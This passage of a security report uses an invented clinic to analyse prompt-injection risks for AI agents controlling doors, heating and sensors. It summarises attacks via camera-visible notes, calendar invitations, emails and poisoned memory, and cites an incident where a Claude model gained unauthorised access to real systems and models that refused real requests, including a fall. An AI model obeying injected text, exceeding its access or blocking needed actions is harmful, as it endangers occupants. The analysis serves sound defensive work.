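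Liu and colleagues decided against speaker verification, which compares a voice with a stored sample of an authorised person's voice, because many devices have changing users and attackers can imitate a voice. Their own filter can also miss a replay or a good clone of the user's voice. Even perfect verification would show only who spoke, not whether that person meant to give the agent an order. For example, a receptionist whose voice is verified might say "the side door will be open" to a patient on the phone.

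Wang and colleagues found that researchers mostly test speaker identity, intended listener and authority one at a time, and often on components such as speech recognisers. Few studies follow a sound through to a physical action, so multiplying the success rates above would not give the probability that somebody will open a particular door.

### Text in view of a camera

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, placed printed notes on a table in front of a robot arm and photographed the scene. They then asked three models that process images and text to plan how the arm should sort plastic fruit and vegetables into baskets. They tested each model with 20 different notes in 1,800 trials. The arm never moved, so the results show what the models planned from pictures of a real workspace.

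Notes that looked like ordinary labels never succeeded. Notes written to look like messages from the system, the operator or a safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on how the task was worded. Spelling out the whole sorting rule in the task raised the notes' overall success rate from 19% to 32% for GPT-4o and from 21% to 41% for Gemini, apparently because the full rule gave the attacker something to rewrite. Responding to a failure with longer instructions may therefore make the agent easier to mislead.

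In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation of its plan mentioned the note. The models had recognized the note and followed it, so better visual recognition would not have helped. Qwen3-VL-32B was the most resistant, but in most of the trials where it resisted, its explanation did not mention the note. Its low attack success rate may come from paying little attention to text in the scene, and a more noticeable sign could raise that rate.

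Samarakoon and colleagues then tried three defences. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| A second call to the model to check the plan | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Covering all text in the image before the model sees it | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

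None of the defences reduced the models' success at sorting fruit, but that task requires no reading. The researchers warn that covering text would spoil tasks that depend on labels, such as handling medication. The agent only uses the clinic's corridor camera to check whether somebody with a toolbox is waiting, so covering text there loses little. It would hide the engineer's name badge, but a badge is weak evidence of identity because anyone can print one.

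An instruction aimed at one device can affect others when one model plans for all of them. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested this in a simulated kitchen where GPT-4o-mini controlled several household robots. By default, a single model call contained every robot's observations and returned an action for each. Text that the researchers placed in one robot's observations also affected what the others did. Giving each robot its own call made the attacks succeed less often but did not stop them, so if the clinic splits its agent in two, each half needs its own model call as well as its own credential. The tests were entirely simulated, and the researchers inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it, so they regard their success rates as an upper limit.

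### When the agent refuses real requests

A defence can score well by making the agent do nothing. For *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) acted out and recorded 17 short scenes with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. In 14 scenes the right response was not to act, because the apparent command came from the television, on-screen text or a conversation between people, or because something only looked like an emergency, such as a yoga pose that resembled a fall. The other three scenes, two with clear commands and one with a real fall, called for action.

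The researchers calculated that simple detectors, such as one that reacts to a keyword or to a body on the floor, would have acted in all 17 scenes, correctly in three and wrongly in 14. The AI models made the opposite mistake. In most set-ups they acted wrongly in at most one of the 14 scenes, but carried out none of the three actions needed. All nine set-ups missed the real fall. The most accurate set-up scored 82% by blocking everything.

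Adding more information didn't reliably help. Giving the vision model an automatic transcript of the sound raised its wrongful actions to four out of 14, because the transcripts contained errors. A model that processed the audio directly mostly asked the user what to do, but it changed its answer in 16 of 17 scenes when rerun. The model used for the vision tests needed about 60 GB of graphics memory, far too much to run all day in a home.

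With only three scenes that called for action, the exact percentages mean little. The refusals of real requests are more convincing, since they appeared in nearly every set-up and persisted in repeated runs of the vision model. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the methods, so that a sensitive physical sensor detects a possible fall and a model filters out false alarms. Choosing the better method for each scene with hindsight would have given 16 right answers out of 17, but they did not build a system that makes the choice. However, all of these models would have cancelled the alarm for the real fall. Until someone shows that a model can recognise such cases, letting it comment on alarms would be safer than letting it cancel them.

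### Injected items that act later

An agent with memory can receive an instruction in one session, for example in an email, and act on it in another. When a session ends, software stores a summary of it. When a later session starts, the software looks up the stored entries that seem relevant and adds them to the model's context. The original email is no longer in the context, so its contents look like information the agent already had.

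In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested whether malicious text that an agent reads in one session can affect what it does in later sessions. They used 155 sequences of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, added one malicious text to a single tool result, and counted only the agent's actions in later sessions. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Tuning the text to each memory system raised attack success by roughly 2% to 31%.

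They also tracked how the text survived. Sometimes the software retrieved the original entry. In other cases the agent acted on the entry and recorded what it had done, which created new entries with the same content. Suppose the clinic's agent opens the side door in June because of its March note, which came from an email, and then records that it let the contractor in as usual. Deleting the March entry would leave the June one, which looks like evidence of a routine.

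*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 50% across two agents, and the prompt-injection defences it tested did not solve the problem. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that checking a single turn is too narrow because the harmful action may happen weeks after the text arrived, so a filter can check either the text or the action, but never both together. In the clinic, the March email requests no action that day, and the June command matches the agent's records.

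*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns that a poisoned memory could make a physical agent repeat an unsafe action. The experiments behind this concern mostly tested software agents, and Wang and colleagues found hardly any on agents that take in sound. A promising remedy is to record each memory's source where the summarising step cannot change it. Wang and colleagues describe a design, PPMF, that does this and checks the source's authority before any high-risk action. With this check, the clinic's agent could use the March note to remind the receptionist about the contractor but not to open the door.

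### Failures without an attacker

Sensors also go wrong by themselves. Suppose the refrigerator thermometer reads a further 0.1 °C too high each week, and the agent keeps adjusting the setpoint to hold the reading at 5 °C. After 30 weeks the thermometer still shows 5 °C and no single reading has looked strange, but the medicines are at 2 °C, the bottom of their permitted range.

A language model can also invent a reading. If the thermometer's battery dies and someone asks the agent for the night's temperatures, the model may fill the gap with plausible numbers. Nagaraja and colleagues faced a similar problem because their robots relied on a language model to judge whether each job was finished, and such judgements can be false. They took their scores from the simulator's records instead. The clinic can likewise have ordinary software write each reading straight to the log and mark any that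 are missing.

Finally, the agent can misunderstand an honest request. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) uses HomeBench, a set of 175,000 smart-home requests. In the hardest category, mixed requests that involve several devices, the best model in the original HomeBench tests handled only 38% correctly. Newer models probably do better, but a request such as "turn the heating down everywhere except the treatment rooms" still gives an agent several chances to make a mistake.

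Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also wrote 50 test cases for failures such as power cuts, cloud outages and sensors that disagree. Letting the agent work in steps and check its progress helped little on the multi-device requests but showed promise on the failures. Only 25 cases were left for testing, so the approach needs more study before anyone relies on it.

### When a second thermometer helps

In the invented example, the clinic adds a second thermometer to the refrigerator, from a different maker and with its own battery and credential. Each is accurate to within 0.5 °C, so two working thermometers can differ by up to 1 °C. A short program, separate from the model, compares their readings. If they differ by more than 1.5 °C, the program stops the agent from changing the setpoint, and if they still differ by that much after 15 minutes, it alerts a nurse.

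One night the first thermometer jumps to 9 °C while the second stays at 5 °C. Because the readings differ by 4 °C, the program blocks the agent's attempt to lower the setpoint, and the refrigerator's own thermostat keeps the medicines at 5 °C. The nurse still has to find out which thermometer is wrong, because the comparison shows only that they disagree. With a third thermometer, the program could use the middle reading. The comparison also catches the slow drift, since the gap passes 1.5 °C after about 15 weeks, when the medicines are at 3.5 °C and still safe.

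Suppose someone posing as the vaccine supplier emails the clinic to ask for colder storage, and the agent lowers the setpoint from 5 °C to 1 °C. Both thermometers correctly show 5 °C before the change and 1 °C some hours later. Because they agree throughout, the comparison program does nothing. An alarm set at 2 °C would eventually alert a nurse, but by then the medicines would be at the edge of their temperature range. Adding more thermometers would not help, because the readings are already accurate.

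Cross-checking also fails when the same cause affects both sensors. If the clinic had connected both thermometers through its building token, an intruder who copied the token might be able to forge both sets of readings. Hatami and colleagues warn that generative models can now produce physically consistent false sensor data, which older anomaly detectors may accept. They argue for proof of where data came from and for checks against the physics of the equipment. A refrigerator full of bottles can't cool from 9 °C to 5 °C in a minute, so a record that shows this is wrong. A careful forger would make the temperature fall slowly, so the physics check mainly catches faults and clumsy attacks.

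### Keeping content apart from commands

Since a model receives instructions and content in one stream, some defences put the content in a different form. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests software that converts untrusted text into an image before the model receives it, while the operator's instructions remain text. In one experiment, the untrusted text was converted to speech instead, and attack success fell from 27.3% to 1.3% for GPT-Audio mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5 Omni plus. During attacks, GPT-Audio mini's success at its assigned task fell from 100% to 91.3%, while Qwen's rose from 82.1% to 93.4%. The attacks followed fixed templates, so an attacker who knew about the conversion might do better. Speech also adds delay and cost, and the paper does not recommend it for deployment.

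Speech works as a defence here, even though Liu and colleagues hijacked models through it, probably because every genuine instruction in the rendering experiment was text. An input's form therefore gave some indication of its authority. A voice assistant's users speak their instructions, so an attacker's voice arrives in the same form as theirs. Converting content therefore suits an agent whose instructions are all typed, like the invented clinic's, better than one that people talk to.

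A stricter rule is to refuse all instructions that arrive through sensors or messages. The clinic could apply it to its camera and thermometer without losing anything, as nobody has a legitimate reason to give orders through them. Applying it to the mailbox would block legitimate requests, because the clinic connected the mailbox so that a boiler engineer could ask for a visit. The rule would also make a voice assistant useless, because users give it instructions by speaking.

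The clinic could instead limit what each input may contribute. A separate model call could look at the camera image and return only yes or no to whether someone is waiting with a toolbox. Another call could read the mail and fill in three fields: the firm, the date and the time. Ordinary software would discard everything else, including any request about the refrigerator, and a receptionist would approve the visit. Someone could still pose as the boiler engineer, and the model could fill in the fields wrongly. But the attacker could supply only a false name or time, and the receptionist could check those by phoning the firm on the number the clinic already has.

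## Rating how risk rises with each connected capability

Restricting what an email can contribute takes work, and the invented clinic can't do it for every connection at once, so it needs to know which connections add the most risk. A rule about which abilities an agent should not combine gives a quick answer. A scoring method takes longer but also ranks the paths, so the clinic can deal with the worst ones first.

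### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against giving an agent three abilities at once:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world

Suppose an assistant can read and send its owner's email. An attacker sends it a message with instructions to forward any password-reset emails to an outside address and then delete them. If the assistant complies, the attacker can take over the owner's accounts without breaking into anything.

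Each ability is useful alone, and people often combine them by accident. Willison's main worry is that users connect tools from several makers, none of whom controls the whole set. A single tool can also supply all three abilities. GitHub's tool server could read private code, read public bug reports that anyone can write, and submit changes that outsiders could see.

Some vendors say their filters catch 95% of such attacks. Willison considers this a failing grade, because an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version gets through. In later posts, Willison (2025) argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three abilities, and that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove.

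Removing the agent's ability to send messages would protect the clinic's mailbox but not its side door, because a burglar who wants the door open doesn't need the agent to send anything.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Its name comes from a 2019 rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, against code that combines untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privileges. Under Meta's version, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

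- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" covers any change to the world, such as deleting a file or turning off a boiler. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions or another reliable check must validate them.

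Meta's example is an email assistant like the one above. The developer can remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data. The developer can also keep A and B and restrict C, either by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft.

An agent may also change its combination of capabilities partway through a session. For example, it could search the web first and then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Meta describes this as a one-way switch. If the agent regained that ability, the web text would still be in its context, and instructions in that text could cause it to send out the internal data it had just read.

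Starting a new session clears the context, but the clinic's agent loads its stored notes into every session. If any of those notes came from an email, every session has property A, even one in which the agent opens no mail.

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, praised the rule for covering far more than data theft, but objected that Meta's diagram marked any combination of two properties as "safe", including A with C. He argued that an agent can do harm without access to anything private if a stranger's text can make it change things. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

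Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on someone's judgement of which systems are sensitive. An installer who thinks of the clinic's boiler as plumbing would reach a different result than a doctor with frail patients in the building.

### Applying the rule to devices

The lock is clearly a sensitive system (B), and opening it changes state (C). Connecting it therefore gives the agent two of the three properties, even if the agent holds no patient records. Any input that can carry a stranger's instructions adds the third. Under the rule, an agent connected to a device like this can either read untrusted content or control the device unsupervised, but not both. The clinic's agent reads mail from strangers, so under the rule it must not open the side door by itself.

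The refrigerator thermometer is different because a temperature can't carry an injected instruction. If the clinic ran an agent connected only to the thermometer and the refrigerator's setpoint, it would have B and C but not A, so it would satisfy the rule. A false reading could still lead it to freeze the medicines.

Meta acknowledges this limit. The rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, and it can fail when a user confirms a warning without thinking. Agents can also do damage while doing a task their own operators gave them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes how a Claude model gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during security tests.

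The rule also doesn't rank risks, which would require a scale. An agent that reads mail from strangers fails the rule in the same way whether it controls one sensitive device or ten, and whether the worst outcome is a burglary or a death.

### Calendar invitations that opened a window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) built such a scale in *Invitation Is All You Need!* after attacking Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in the voice-operated Google Assistant. Depending on the version, the assistants could read a user's email and calendar, open other apps, and control lights, heating and windows through Google Home. The researchers attacked only their own accounts and devices.

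In the attacks on home devices, the attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. The attacker needed the victim's email address and calendar settings that let the invitation appear, but not access to the victim's account. Nothing happened until the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, which caused it to read the title. When the victim then thanked Gemini, it opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights.

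Google had tried to prevent one part of the assistant from triggering another. Separate agents handled the calendar and the home, each with a private context, and only a central model could call them. The separation did not help, because the central model received whatever the calendar agent reported, including the injected text in the title, and could then call the home agent. A clinic that splits its agent in two and then adds a coordinator would recreate this weakness.

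The researchers rated 14 scenarios in five groups.

| How the attack works | Outcome and rating |
|---|---|
| Changes what the assistant says in one session | Abusive speech (High), spam (Medium), phishing (Very High) |
| Changes its long-term memory | Disinformation (Low) |
| Misuses the agent that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (Medium) |
| Triggers a different agent | Opening windows (Critical), switching on the boiler (High), switching lights (High) |
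| Opens other apps on the phone | Downloading a file (Medium), locating the user (High), streaming the user's video through Zoom (Critical), stealing meeting titles (Very High), stealing email subjects (Critical), a worm that spreads by email (Critical) |

Some of these ratings rest on less evidence than others. The researchers extrapolated the phishing and the worm from their other attacks, and relied on an earlier demonstration by Johann Rehberger for the disinformation. The physical effects are better supported, since the researchers filmed the devices responding in a flat.

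The researchers report that 73% of the threats rated High to Critical, but their table shows ten out of 14, or 71%. They carried out the Zoom attack both by invitation and by email, so the higher figure may come from counting it twice, giving 11 out of 15. The difference is trivial. Both percentages measure the share of the researchers' chosen scenarios that rated High to Critical, not how often attacks succeed.

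### How the scoring works

Nassi and colleagues adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. The method rates each threat's impact and likelihood, then looks up the combination in a table.

To rate impact, the assessor scores the financial, operational, safety and privacy damage from Negligible to Critical and uses the highest of the four ratings. A financial loss is Severe from $1,000 and Critical above $10,000. On the safety scale, switching on a boiler is Moderate, opening a window that a burglar could use is Severe, and anything life-threatening is Critical. The researchers rated the open window Critical overall because somebody could photograph the occupant through it, which is a privacy harm.

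Likelihood is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 3. A higher score means an easier attack.

| Factor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laptop or phone | Graphics processor, server or special radio | Cluster of graphics processors | Restricted tools, such as Pegasus spyware |
| Expertise | Layperson | Bachelor's-level computing skills | Doctoral-level AI skills | Team of experts |
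| Opportunity | Any time | Often | About once a month | About once a year |
| Knowledge | Public information | Victim's email address | Victim's password | How the assistant works inside |
| Preparation | Under a day | Under a week | Under a month | Under a year |
| Victim's part | None | Something routine | Something unusual | Extensive, such as supplying information |

An average score of 2.4 or more is rated Very Likely, 1.8 to 2.4 Likely, 1.2 to 1.8 Moderately Likely, 0.6 to 1.2 Unlikely, and anything lower Very Unlikely. The researchers describe the attacker in a typical calendar attack as a graduate with a laptop who can act at any time, knows the victim's address, prepares in under a day and waits for a routine question. The six scores for these conditions are 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 15, and 15/6 = 2.5, which is Very Likely.

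The final table combines the two ratings.

| | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very Likely** | Low | Medium | High | Very High | Critical |
| **Likely** | Low | Medium | High | High | Very High |
| **Moderately Likely** | Very Low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| **Unlikely** | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Very Unlikely** | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Low |

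### Google's fixes and the lower ratings

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. By June, Google said it had added confirmations for sensitive actions such as controlling devices, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It had tested these defenses internally by rerunning the original attacks with many variations. Google's statement calls the attacks "theoretical", although one of them turned on a boiler.

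Nassi and colleagues then rated the threats again and found that all 14 fell to between Very Low and Medium. This was a calculation and not a new round of attacks. They assumed five safeguards of their own design, which only partly match Google's:

- keeping each agent's context private
- checking inputs and outputs with simple rules
- comparing what the assistant would do with and without the outside content
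- asking the user to confirm actions that involve outside content
- stopping one request from setting off a chain of agents or tools

They judged that getting past all five would require doctoral-level skills (1), a cluster of graphics processors (1), knowledge of the safeguards' design (0) and months of preparation (0). The attacker could still act at any time (3) and rely on a routine question (2). The six scores average 7/6 = 1.17, which is Unlikely. With the impacts unchanged, six threats were rated Medium, four Low and four Very Low.

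The result is fragile, because 1.17 is just under the 1.2 boundary. If preparation took three weeks instead of several months, the preparation score would rise from 0 to 1 and the average to 8/6 = 1.33. The threats would then be Moderately Likely, and all six Medium ratings would become High.

Later attacks make the optimistic scores harder to believe. According to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* (2026), researchers at SafeBreach, Yair's company, found another way to take over Gemini and control home devices. They reported it in August 2025, within about two months of Google's statement, and Google fixed it in November. Android Authority describes another calendar attack, by the security firm Miggo, whose head of research said it worked despite the changes Google had made after the SafeBreach attack. Google has since added protections against Miggo's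 attack. The researchers were specialists, but their success suggests that the real safeguards were easier to get past than the reassessment assumed.

### Scoring the path from the mailbox to the lock

The clinic can use the same method to rate an email that persuades the agent to open the side door at night. The attacker needs a laptop (3) and some technical skill (2), and can send the email at any time (3). The address of the facilities mailbox is on the clinic's website (3), and writing the message takes less than a day (3). Nobody at the clinic has to do anything, because the agent reads new mail by itself (3). The six scores total 17 and average 2.83, which is Very Likely. This average is higher than for the calendar attacks, where the victim had to ask a question and the attacker had to know a personal address.

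If the building is empty at night and the patient records are locked away elsewhere, the impact is Severe because a burglar could get in, and the path rates Very High. If a nurse sometimes worked there alone at night, the outcome could be life-threatening and the rating would be Critical.

Suppose the clinic adds a confirmation, so that the door stays locked until a receptionist presses "approve" on her phone. The attack now needs her cooperation, so the score for the victim's part falls. Even if the clinic gives it the lowest possible score, 0, the total is 14 and the average is 14/6 = 2.33. The path becomes Likely, and its rating drops one step, from Very High to High. If the clinic decided that pressing a button was merely unusual and scored it 1, the average would be 2.5, which is still Very Likely, and the rating would stay Very High.

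A safeguard that stops the door from opening without a person's agreement should count for more than that. It counts for too little because the rating averages six factors. When five score 3 and the sixth scores 0, the average is still 15/6 = 2.5. An attack that required spyware only a few governments own would therefore rate Very Likely as long as everything else about it was easy. But an attacker has to get past every obstacle, and getting past five doesn't make up for failing at the sixth.

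Multiplying probabilities describes this better. Suppose the agent falls for 20% of forged emails. If the receptionist approves one in ten of the resulting requests, the door opens for 2% of the emails. If she approves nine in ten out of habit, it opens for 18%. Her confirmation prevents 90% of the openings in the first case and 10% in the second, yet the scoring method rates both as High.

Using the lowest score instead of the average would cause the opposite error. A 0 for the victim's part would make the attack Very Unlikely and the path Low, even if the receptionist pressed the button carelessly. The clinic could reasonably use the average to compare paths that have no strong barrier. For paths that do have one, such as human approval, it should separately estimate how often the barrier would fail.

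### Adding one capability at a time

The table below applies the method to the invented clinic's agent as the clinic connects one thing after another. Each row includes the connections from the rows above it and shows the worst new thing an outsider could do. The six scores are, in order, equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation and victim's part. The table covers physical harm to people and property, but not data theft.

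| Capability added | Worst new path | Likelihood | Impact | Rating | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Someone with a stolen staff login gets strange answers | 3+2+2+1+3+3 = 14; 2.33, Likely | Negligible | Low | None |
| Thermometer and camera | A sign in view of the camera leads the agent to misinform a nurse | 3+2+2+3+3+2 = 15; 2.50, Very Likely | Minor | Medium | A, B |
| Mailbox, reading only | An email does the same | 3+2+3+3+3+2 = 16; 2.67, Very Likely | Minor | Medium | A, B |
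| Network credentials (the building token) | An intruder copies the token from the agent's computer and opens the front door | 3+2+3+1+2+3 = 14; 2.33, Likely | Severe | High | A, B |
| Heating | An email turns off the heating | 3+2+3+3+3+3 = 17; 2.83, Very Likely | Moderate | High | A, B, C |
| Side-door lock | An email opens the door at night | 3+2+3+3+3+3 = 17; 2.83, Very Likely | Severe | Very High | A, B, C |

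Adding the token raises the rating from Medium to High, although the agent behaves exactly as before. At that stage its software has no function for commanding devices, so no email could make it open anything. The whole increase comes from the chance that somebody copies the token. The rating would rise less if the agent's credential controlled only the heating.

Connecting the lock causes the last jump because it completes a route from an email sent by anyone to a Severe outcome. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides attacks of this kind into seven steps, starting with injection and ending with the attacker's final action. In between, the attacker may override the model's restrictions, explore the system, plant something in its memory, set up a channel for further commands, and spread to other systems or users. The paper offers the steps as an aid to thinking, and an attack need not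 follow all of them. In the clinic, an attacker could inject instructions through the camera or mailbox, persist in the stored notes, and use the lock for a harmful final action, without which the injection would achieve very little.

The order of installation therefore determines which connection seems to be the dangerous one. Suppose the clinic had connected the lock first, to an agent that took only typed instructions from staff. An attacker would have needed a stolen login, so the average would have been 2.33 and the rating High. Adding the camera later would have let anyone in the corridor try an attack with a printed sign, raising the average to 16/6 = 2.67 and the rating to Very High. The clinic might then have blamed the camera, even though it looks more harmless than the lock.

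Connecting the heating does not change the rating because the method counts only the worst path. The new path from email to heating rates High, but the agent already had a High path through the token. Ten more High paths would not change the rating either, although the clinic would be worse off.

Connecting the mailbox doesn't change the rating either, which is more misleading because only people who visit the clinic can hold up a sign to its camera, while anyone in the world can write to the mailbox. The score for opportunity rises by one point, but the average stays in the Very Likely band. The six factors measure how hard the attack is for one attacker, not how many people could try it. Nassi and colleagues note that sending the same invitation to more victims takes almost no extra effort.

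The Rule of Two requires supervision once the heating is connected, one step before the lock. With the camera connected, the agent already has A, because strangers can put text in front of it, and B, because its images show patients. Connecting the heating adds C. Turning down a boiler reveals nothing about those patients, so the rule may be too strict for the heating, but it would make the clinic set up some supervision before it connected the lock.

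Two things outside the table would rate higher than the lock. If the agent's software let it send email, the lethal trifecta would be complete, and someone could use a message to request pictures of patients. Nassi and colleagues rate live video or audio recordings and stolen emails as Critical privacy harms. If the clinic puts its corridor images in the same class, this path is Critical even with no device connected. The clinic's mailbox password already permits sending, so only the lack of an email-sending function in the agent's software prevents this.

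The other is the refrigerator's setpoint, which the agent controls in the full installation. An emailed request for colder storage could lead the agent to freeze a vaccine, and a patient who received it would be unprotected against a disease that can kill, so the impact on the researchers' scale is Critical. The likelihood is 2.83, the same as for the lock, so the path rates Critical. The clinic's highest physical risk therefore comes from a path that nobody wanted, and the clinic can remove it without losing any function it uses.

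### How often the model follows the attacker

None of the six factors measures how often the model obeys an injected instruction, although current models differ widely in this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to get 13 leading models to do something harmful while hiding it from the user. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

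Newer models resist prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on 0.2% of first attempts and in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure within 15 attempts was 20.0%. The figure for repeated attempts is the relevant one for the clinic, because anyone can send its mailbox 15 emails or more.

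The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios and suggests that this version of the problem may be solved. This is progress, but it doesn't show that the success rate of attacks is zero. If the scenarios were independent samples, a true rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with this result.

Tests that use a fixed set of attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Willison describes an October 2025 paper by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and 12 other researchers on 12 published defences. Attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of them. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Human attackers competing for a $20,000 prize fund got past all 12. The paper tested defences from 2025, so its percentages don't apply to the newest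 models, but anyone who attacks a particular clinic can adapt in the same way.

The choice of model matters especially for an agent that runs on site, because it often uses an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. Within 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model.

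Replacing Nemotron with Gemini 4 Argon would cut successful attacks about fortyfold on this test, but the clinic's rating for the lock might not change. If the clinic decided that attacking Gemini took doctoral-level skills instead of a graduate's, and most of a week instead of a day, the total would fall from 17 to 15 and the average to 2.5. The path would still be Very Likely and its rating Very High. The clinic should record the model's measured failure rate beside the rating, and look it up again whenever the supplier changes the model.

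## Choosing where the agent runs and how its commands travel

The models that best resist injected instructions mostly run in their makers' data centres. An agent that keeps all its data in the building has to use a model that fits on its own computer, and that model is usually weaker. Where the agent runs therefore affects how often instructions injected through a stranger's email succeed, who sees the patients' images, who installs security updates and what a thief gains by stealing the computer.

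### Cloud, local or hybrid

Zhan and colleagues distinguish three architectures. In a cloud-hosted deployment, the model and the software that runs the agent's loop sit in a data centre and reach the devices over the internet. In an edge-local deployment, everything runs on hardware in the building, often as several agents that exchange messages through a local server. In a hybrid deployment, local software sends the commands and a cloud model does the heavy computing.

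| | Cloud-hosted | Edge-local | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Readings, commands and everything the model reads leave the building | Data stay in the building unless the software falls back to the cloud | Whatever the model reads leaves, while device commands can stay |
| Delay | Every step waits for the internet | No step waits for the internet, but a small computer runs a model slowly | Decisions wait for the internet, and commands do not |
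| Central oversight | One place to keep records and enforce rules | Records and rules are spread over several machines | The provider sees the model's work and the building sees the commands |
| Patching | The provider updates the agent | The owner updates everything | Each updates its own part |
| Physical exposure | A thief gets devices, but not the agent | A thief may get the model, the data and the credentials | A thief may get the data and the credentials |

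*Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, adds that cloud response times vary with the connection and that sending data off the device can break rules about where an organisation may store that data.

A cloud provider can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, but a flaw in its systems can expose all of them. Zhan and colleagues cite a February 2026 breach in which compromised credentials gave access to about 7,000 DJI robot vacuums. A provider's update can also change how the agent behaves, whereas a local model stays as the clinic tested it until the clinic replaces it.

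In exchange for that stability, the owner takes on work the provider used to do. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* makes the customer responsible for checking that the hardware, software and model are trustworthy. A disconnected device also can't receive notice that a key has been revoked.

Zhan and colleagues warn that a hybrid inherits the weaknesses of the other two designs unless someone divides the work carefully. Nobody has done this for the fictional clinic's hybrid, which sends corridor images to a cloud provider and keeps the token for the whole building on a computer in the back office.

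### What a small local model can do

Running the model at home would keep the images there, but it takes a capable model and enough memory to hold it. *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?* (Radovič, Canini and Pejović, 2026) reports tests of models of different sizes as agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in simulated apps. Each model issued a command, read the result and chose the next command. No model with fewer than 5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) completed more than 5.9% of the ordinary tasks, and those below 2 billion completed none. A 12-billion-parameter model completed 73%, but its parameters alone take up about 6 GB of memory even when compressed. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tried to run the models for their smart-home agent themselves, but had memory problems and moved to a hosting service.

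Simple commands are easier than multi-step tasks. *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) ran a 3-billion-parameter model on a computer costing £200 to £300 and gave it 30 commands that named both the device and the action, such as turning on the bedroom light. The model carried out 26 correctly and never switched on anything extra. Each command took about 10.5 seconds, which is tolerable for heating, but an agent with this error rate shouldn't be the only thing that locks a door at night.

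Radovič and colleagues propose a way to use a large model without sending it the data. The cloud model receives the user's request and writes a program, which then runs on the local device. Where the program has to interpret something, such as whether an email concerns the boiler, it sends one narrow question to a small local model. With the best of three cloud models, the programs completed 45.8% of ordinary tasks without the local model and 60.7% with it. The same cloud model completed 81.0% when it could read all the data itself. A local model with 2 billion parameters did as well as one with 9 billion, so the local computer doesn't need to be powerful.

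This design may also help against prompt injection, although the researchers did not test that. The cloud model writes its plan before the program opens any email, so an email cannot change the plan, but it can still trick the small model into giving a wrong answer. If the program crashes, the device sends the cloud model an error report, which may contain some of the data.

### How MQTT carries a command

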